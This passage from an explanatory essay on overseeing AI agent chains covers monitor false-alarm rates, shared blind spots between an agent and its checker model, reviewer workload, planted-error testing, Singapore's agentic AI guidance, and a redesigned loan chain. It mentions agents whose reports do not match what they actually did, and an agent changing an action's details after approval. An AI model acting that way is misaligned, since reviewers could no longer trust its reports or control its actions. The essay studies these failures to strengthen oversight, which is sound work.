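False alarms would also be a larger problem in ordinary work. In a test where half the requests were violations, the monitor wrongly flagged five of 120 legitimate requests, and 95.5% of its alerts were correct. If only 100 of 10,000 requests were violations, the same detection and false-alarm rates would produce about 89 correct alerts and 410 false ones. Fewer than one alert in five would be correct, and a reviewer could soon learn to dismiss them. Five false alarms are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely, but any system that looks for rare violations will have this problem unless that rate is very low.

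Hossain and colleagues suggest letting the monitor block clear violations and sending the "unknown" cases to a person, with a note of what evidence is missing. This division of work seems sensible, provided there aren't too many unknown cases to read.

### Blind spots that checkers share with agents

A second model is less useful as a checker if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models both accept a false claim. If they wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both accept is:

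p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%, both accept 0.5% of them when their errors are independent. If the better model makes only errors that the other also makes, both accept 5% of false claims, ten times as many.

People often suggest using a checker from a different family of models. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models, reading each model's judgment from its internal activity. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. In the example with 10% and 5% error rates, that difference would reduce the share of false claims that both models accept from 2.9% to 2.2%. In the tests, the share fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the models, but rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. A checker's accuracy can therefore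 matter as much as its family. However, the models judged fixed claims, and errors may be more correlated when one model checks another's work.

Using better models may not stop an agent and its checker from making the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that more capable models tended to make more similar mistakes. These studies predate current models, but they are a reason to test a new agent and checker together.

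Even a different type of model may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how language models and Jev, the model that picks an answer without writing out its reasoning, graded work against set criteria. The language models made nearly all of the same confident errors as Jev. But in the test with outdated summaries, a model that reasoned first avoided most of Jev's errors. An organisation can't assume that either result will hold for its own chain.

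Gorbett and colleagues offer a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask two models to judge a claim and its opposite, for instance that 61 is below 72 and that it is above 72. If both models accept both statements, they share an error. But if both accept only the false statement, their answers are consistent, so the test misses the error.

A program that adds up the original payslips is a better safeguard for the loan than a second model that reads the same summary, because a misleading summary can't affect it. The program can still go wrong, for example if a payslip is missing.

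### What to show the reviewer

Hossain and colleagues recommend that an approval screen show four things: the user's original restriction word for word, the exact action awaiting approval, the combined effect of that action and the earlier steps, and links to the evidence. In their experiment, people approved fewer unsafe requests when they had these facts, though it was uncertain whether organising the facts helped.

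An agent could change a recipient or file after the reviewer has answered, so the monitor ties each approval to the details on the reviewer's screen and checks again if those details change. If the record has a gap, the screen should show the gap instead of a confident conclusion.

The evidence must also be independent of the agent's account. When Zhou and colleagues watched people use agents, the most frequent error was a mismatch between what the agent reported doing and what it did. In one case, the activity list recorded a click on 4 July as a trip's start date, but the screenshot showed 9 July. A person who checked only the list would have approved the wrong date.

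Reviewers may trust a statement of the combined effect without opening the evidence, so an organisation should occasionally plant a wrong statement and see whether they notice.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest several ways to keep reviewers thinking. Reviewers could record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" Auditors can also use the recorded views. If officers often favour a loan at first and then sign a refusal, the software is probably influencing them, and an auditor can check whether those changes were improvements. But a question repeated 100 times a day becomes a formality, so it suits a few full reviews better than hundreds of quick ones.

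They also recommend batch review, in which a person judges related actions together after the agent finishes a logical unit of work. The reviewer could then notice a cumulative violation that they would miss in separate prompts. Batch review is safe only if the actions have not yet taken effect or are easy to undo.

### How much review people can do

Suppose five reviewers share 2,000 cases a day, and each works six hours. They have 30 hours between them, or 54 seconds per case. If a real review takes ten minutes, they can do 180 a day, which is 9%. Reviewing all 2,000 properly would take 56 people.

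The organisation then has to choose between glancing at every decision and fully reviewing a few. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 decisions are wrong, and reviewers catch 10% of the wrong decisions they glance at and 70% of those they review fully.

| Use of the 30 hours | Wrong decisions reviewed | Wrong decisions caught |
|---|---|---|
| 54 seconds on every case | 40 | 4 |
| Ten minutes on 180 random cases | 3.6 | 2.5 |
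| Ten minutes on 180 cases, chosen so that they include half the wrong decisions | 20 | 14 |

The catch rates are invented, but they show that thorough review helps only if something directs it to the right cases. In the Swedish mammography trial, software did this by sending the highest-risk examinations to a second radiologist.

Selection also has a drawback. If the program overlooks a type of error, nobody reviews the cases that contain it, and the organisation may never learn about them. The reviewers could keep 30 of their 180 places for cases chosen at random. If the catch rate stayed the same and the selected cases were equally likely to be wrong, this would reduce the expected number of wrong decisions caught from 14 to about 12, but the organisation would learn something about the cases that the program does not select.

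Even six hours may be optimistic, because attention declines during long sessions. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and shared shifts for long-running work. They also recommend removing targets for the number of approvals and not letting people review work they benefit from approving. These measures make review more expensive. If the organisation can't afford them, it can process fewer cases or admit that software decides most of them. If it cut each review to 54 seconds instead, every case would still have a named reviewer, but most people affected would have little protection.

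### Measuring whether reviewers catch errors

An organisation can estimate what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors in the work they review. Airport baggage screening software does this by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags, and then notifies the screener that it was a test. Mitchell and colleagues recommend the same method for reviewing agents' work, with a break, a change of task or retraining for reviewers who miss the planted errors.

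Estimating how many errors reviewers catch takes a fairly large sample. If they catch 14 of 100 planted errors, the true rate is probably between about 9% and 22%. With 140 out of 1,000, the range narrows to about 12% to 16%. Results for one person are much less certain. Someone who catches 3 of 20 could have a true rate from about 5% to 36%, so a manager shouldn't rank staff on a test that small.

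The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. To test for the actual failure, the lender would have to enter a seasonal worker's application at step one, let the chain apply the wrong label, and see whether anyone stops the refusal. A misspelled name on the refusal letter would test only whether the loan clerk notices spelling mistakes. The lender should also plant some sound applications, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

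Frequent tests may make reviewers more alert than usual, which would make their measured catch rate too high. The organisation should therefore plant errors rarely and over a long period. If it plants 20 errors a day among 2,000 cases, it will have a sample of 100 after a working week. It must also make sure that no planted case leads to a real payment, letter or denial.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking how long reviews take and how often reviewers disagree with the agent. If reviews get faster while the work gets more complex, reviewers may be paying less attention, although experience could also make them faster. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this tracking is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may try to improve the measurements rather than the reviews. For example, a reviewer who knows that the company records review times can leave a file open while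 doing something else.

Planted errors can't reveal a problem that nobody has thought of, so the organisation also needs random audits, in which someone who didn't take part in the decision examines the whole file. But if an auditor finds no errors in 50 refused applications, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. To bring that upper limit down to 1%, the auditor would need to find no errors in about 300 applications.

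Outcomes are another independent check, but they don't reveal every mistake. A lender learns when someone it approved fails to repay, but not whether someone it refused would have repaid. To find out, it could approve a random sample of the borderline loans it would normally refuse and track whether they are repaid. Defaults could cost the lender money and harm borrowers, so it would need a limit on the amounts and a fair way to choose.

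An organisation should do as much of this testing as possible before it relies on the reviewers, as Green proposes for government algorithms. It should repeat the tests whenever the model or the data changes.

### Guidance from Singapore

Singapore has published some of the most specific guidance on these questions. It launched a governance framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026, according to the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). An update on 20 May added case studies and advice on automation bias, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

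IMDA, the government agency that wrote the framework, advises organisations to require human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to audit human oversight regularly to check that it still works. The second recommendation matters more for the loan clerk, whose six approvals would look satisfactory until somebody tested them. Planted errors and random audits are two ways to test oversight.

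The Singapore Consensus, the separate statement of research priorities, also bases approval points on an action's risk and reversibility. It adds that organisations can relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. That is reasonable if organisations judge reliability by outcomes. A long record of approvals would not be enough, because the clerk could approve thousands of correctly labelled steps while the chain kept refusing seasonal workers. Zhu and Cai are stricter and would widen an agent's authority only where evidence shows that its operators can detect failures, recover safely and keep control.

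### The loan application, redesigned

The lender in the invented example processes 200 applications a day, and its clerk spends 400 minutes on step approvals. The same time would pay for 40 full reviews of ten minutes each. A redesigned chain could use it like this:

| | Original chain | Redesigned chain |
|---|---|---|
| Job labels | Seasonal work counts as "irregular" | Staff add "seasonal", and unfamiliar jobs go to a person |
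| Counted income | The chain passes on only a total | The total carries links to each payslip and the rule applied to it |
| Automated checks | None before the letter | A program recalculates income under the written policy and checks the name on the letter |
| Human review | A yes or no at each of six steps | A loan officer judges selected applications as a whole |
| Reviewer's powers | Stop the chain | Grant, refuse, offer a smaller loan, or correct a step and rerun the chain |

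Suppose the chain proposes 60 refusals a day. The officer reviews 25 that the program flags because the recalculated income differs, information is missing, or a different label would change the result. The officer also reviews ten of the remaining refusals, chosen at random, and five approvals. If the program flags more than 25, the lender has to add staff or delay some letters, because shortening the reviews would bring back the original problem.

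The woman with the school and ferry jobs would now probably get her loan. Even if step three still labelled her ferry job "irregular", the program would apply the policy on recurring income, count all €36,000 and hold back the refusal.

The officer would first see the applicant's documents and record a view on whether she could repay. The next screen would quote the policy on recurring income and show the letter about to go out. It would also show, above the buttons, that the refusal depends on leaving out €6,000 of her ferry pay, with links to the payslips. The officer could correct the figure and grant the loan.

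Before adopting this design, the lender should run the same 100 test applications through both versions of the chain, using different reviewers for each. Some applications should contain errors introduced at early steps, and some should deserve a refusal. The lender can then compare how many wrong decisions get through, how many sound ones the reviewers overturn, and how long the work takes. Dropping the six approvals may let through some errors that the clerk used to catch, and the comparison would help show whether the new checks make up for them.

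Some mistakes would remain even after a good redesign. If the payslips from an applicant's third job never reached the file, the program and the officer would work from the same incomplete documents. The refusal letter should therefore list the income the lender counted and the amount that would have been enough. The applicant could then see that a job was missing and ask the officer to reopen the case.
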